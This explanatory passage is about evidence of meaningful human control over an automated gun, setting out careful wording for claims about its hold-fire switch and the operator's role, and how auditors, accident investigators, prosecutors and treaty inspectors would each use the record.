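
| If this evidence is missing | Do not write | Write instead |
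|---|---|---|
| Inspection or configuration record of this gun | "The gun had a hold-fire switch" | "Guns of this type have a hold-fire switch" |
| Link and circuit data from the engagement | "The interrupt was operational" | "The switch passed its last test at 23:30" |
| Display record | "The operator had 12 seconds to react" | "The gun fired 12 seconds after it marked the track as hostile" |
| Orders, workload and voice recordings | "The operator failed to intervene" | "The log contains no hold command before the shot" |
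| Evidence that she examined and accepted the track | "The operator approved the engagement" | "The operator opened the track's details and did not hold fire" |

A record of an operator's approval would not fully establish that the operator exercised judgement. Firlej and Taeihagh quote an American delegation to the CCW talks, which observed that an operator who only reflexively presses a button to approve strikes exercises little, if any, judgement.

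The four examiners would use this file differently. The auditors can report that the gun had an interrupt that was very probably working, but that the armed force has not supported its claim about the operator. They can recommend that the base keep voice recordings longer and give cleared auditors access to the standing orders. Accident investigators can recommend that the flashing alert appear as soon as the code does, without waiting for the missing items.

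A prosecutor would have a weak case against the operator. Three of the 20 rested crews also let the gun fire, and nobody has established what her orders were. The prosecutor would also have to prove whatever knowledge or recklessness the offence requires, and a code on an open panel does not prove that she understood it. A treaty inspector would look at the state rather than the operator. If the treaty required a supervisor with the power to intervene, the inspector would most need to know her orders, because a rule requiring her to ask permission first could have used up the three-second margin on every shift.
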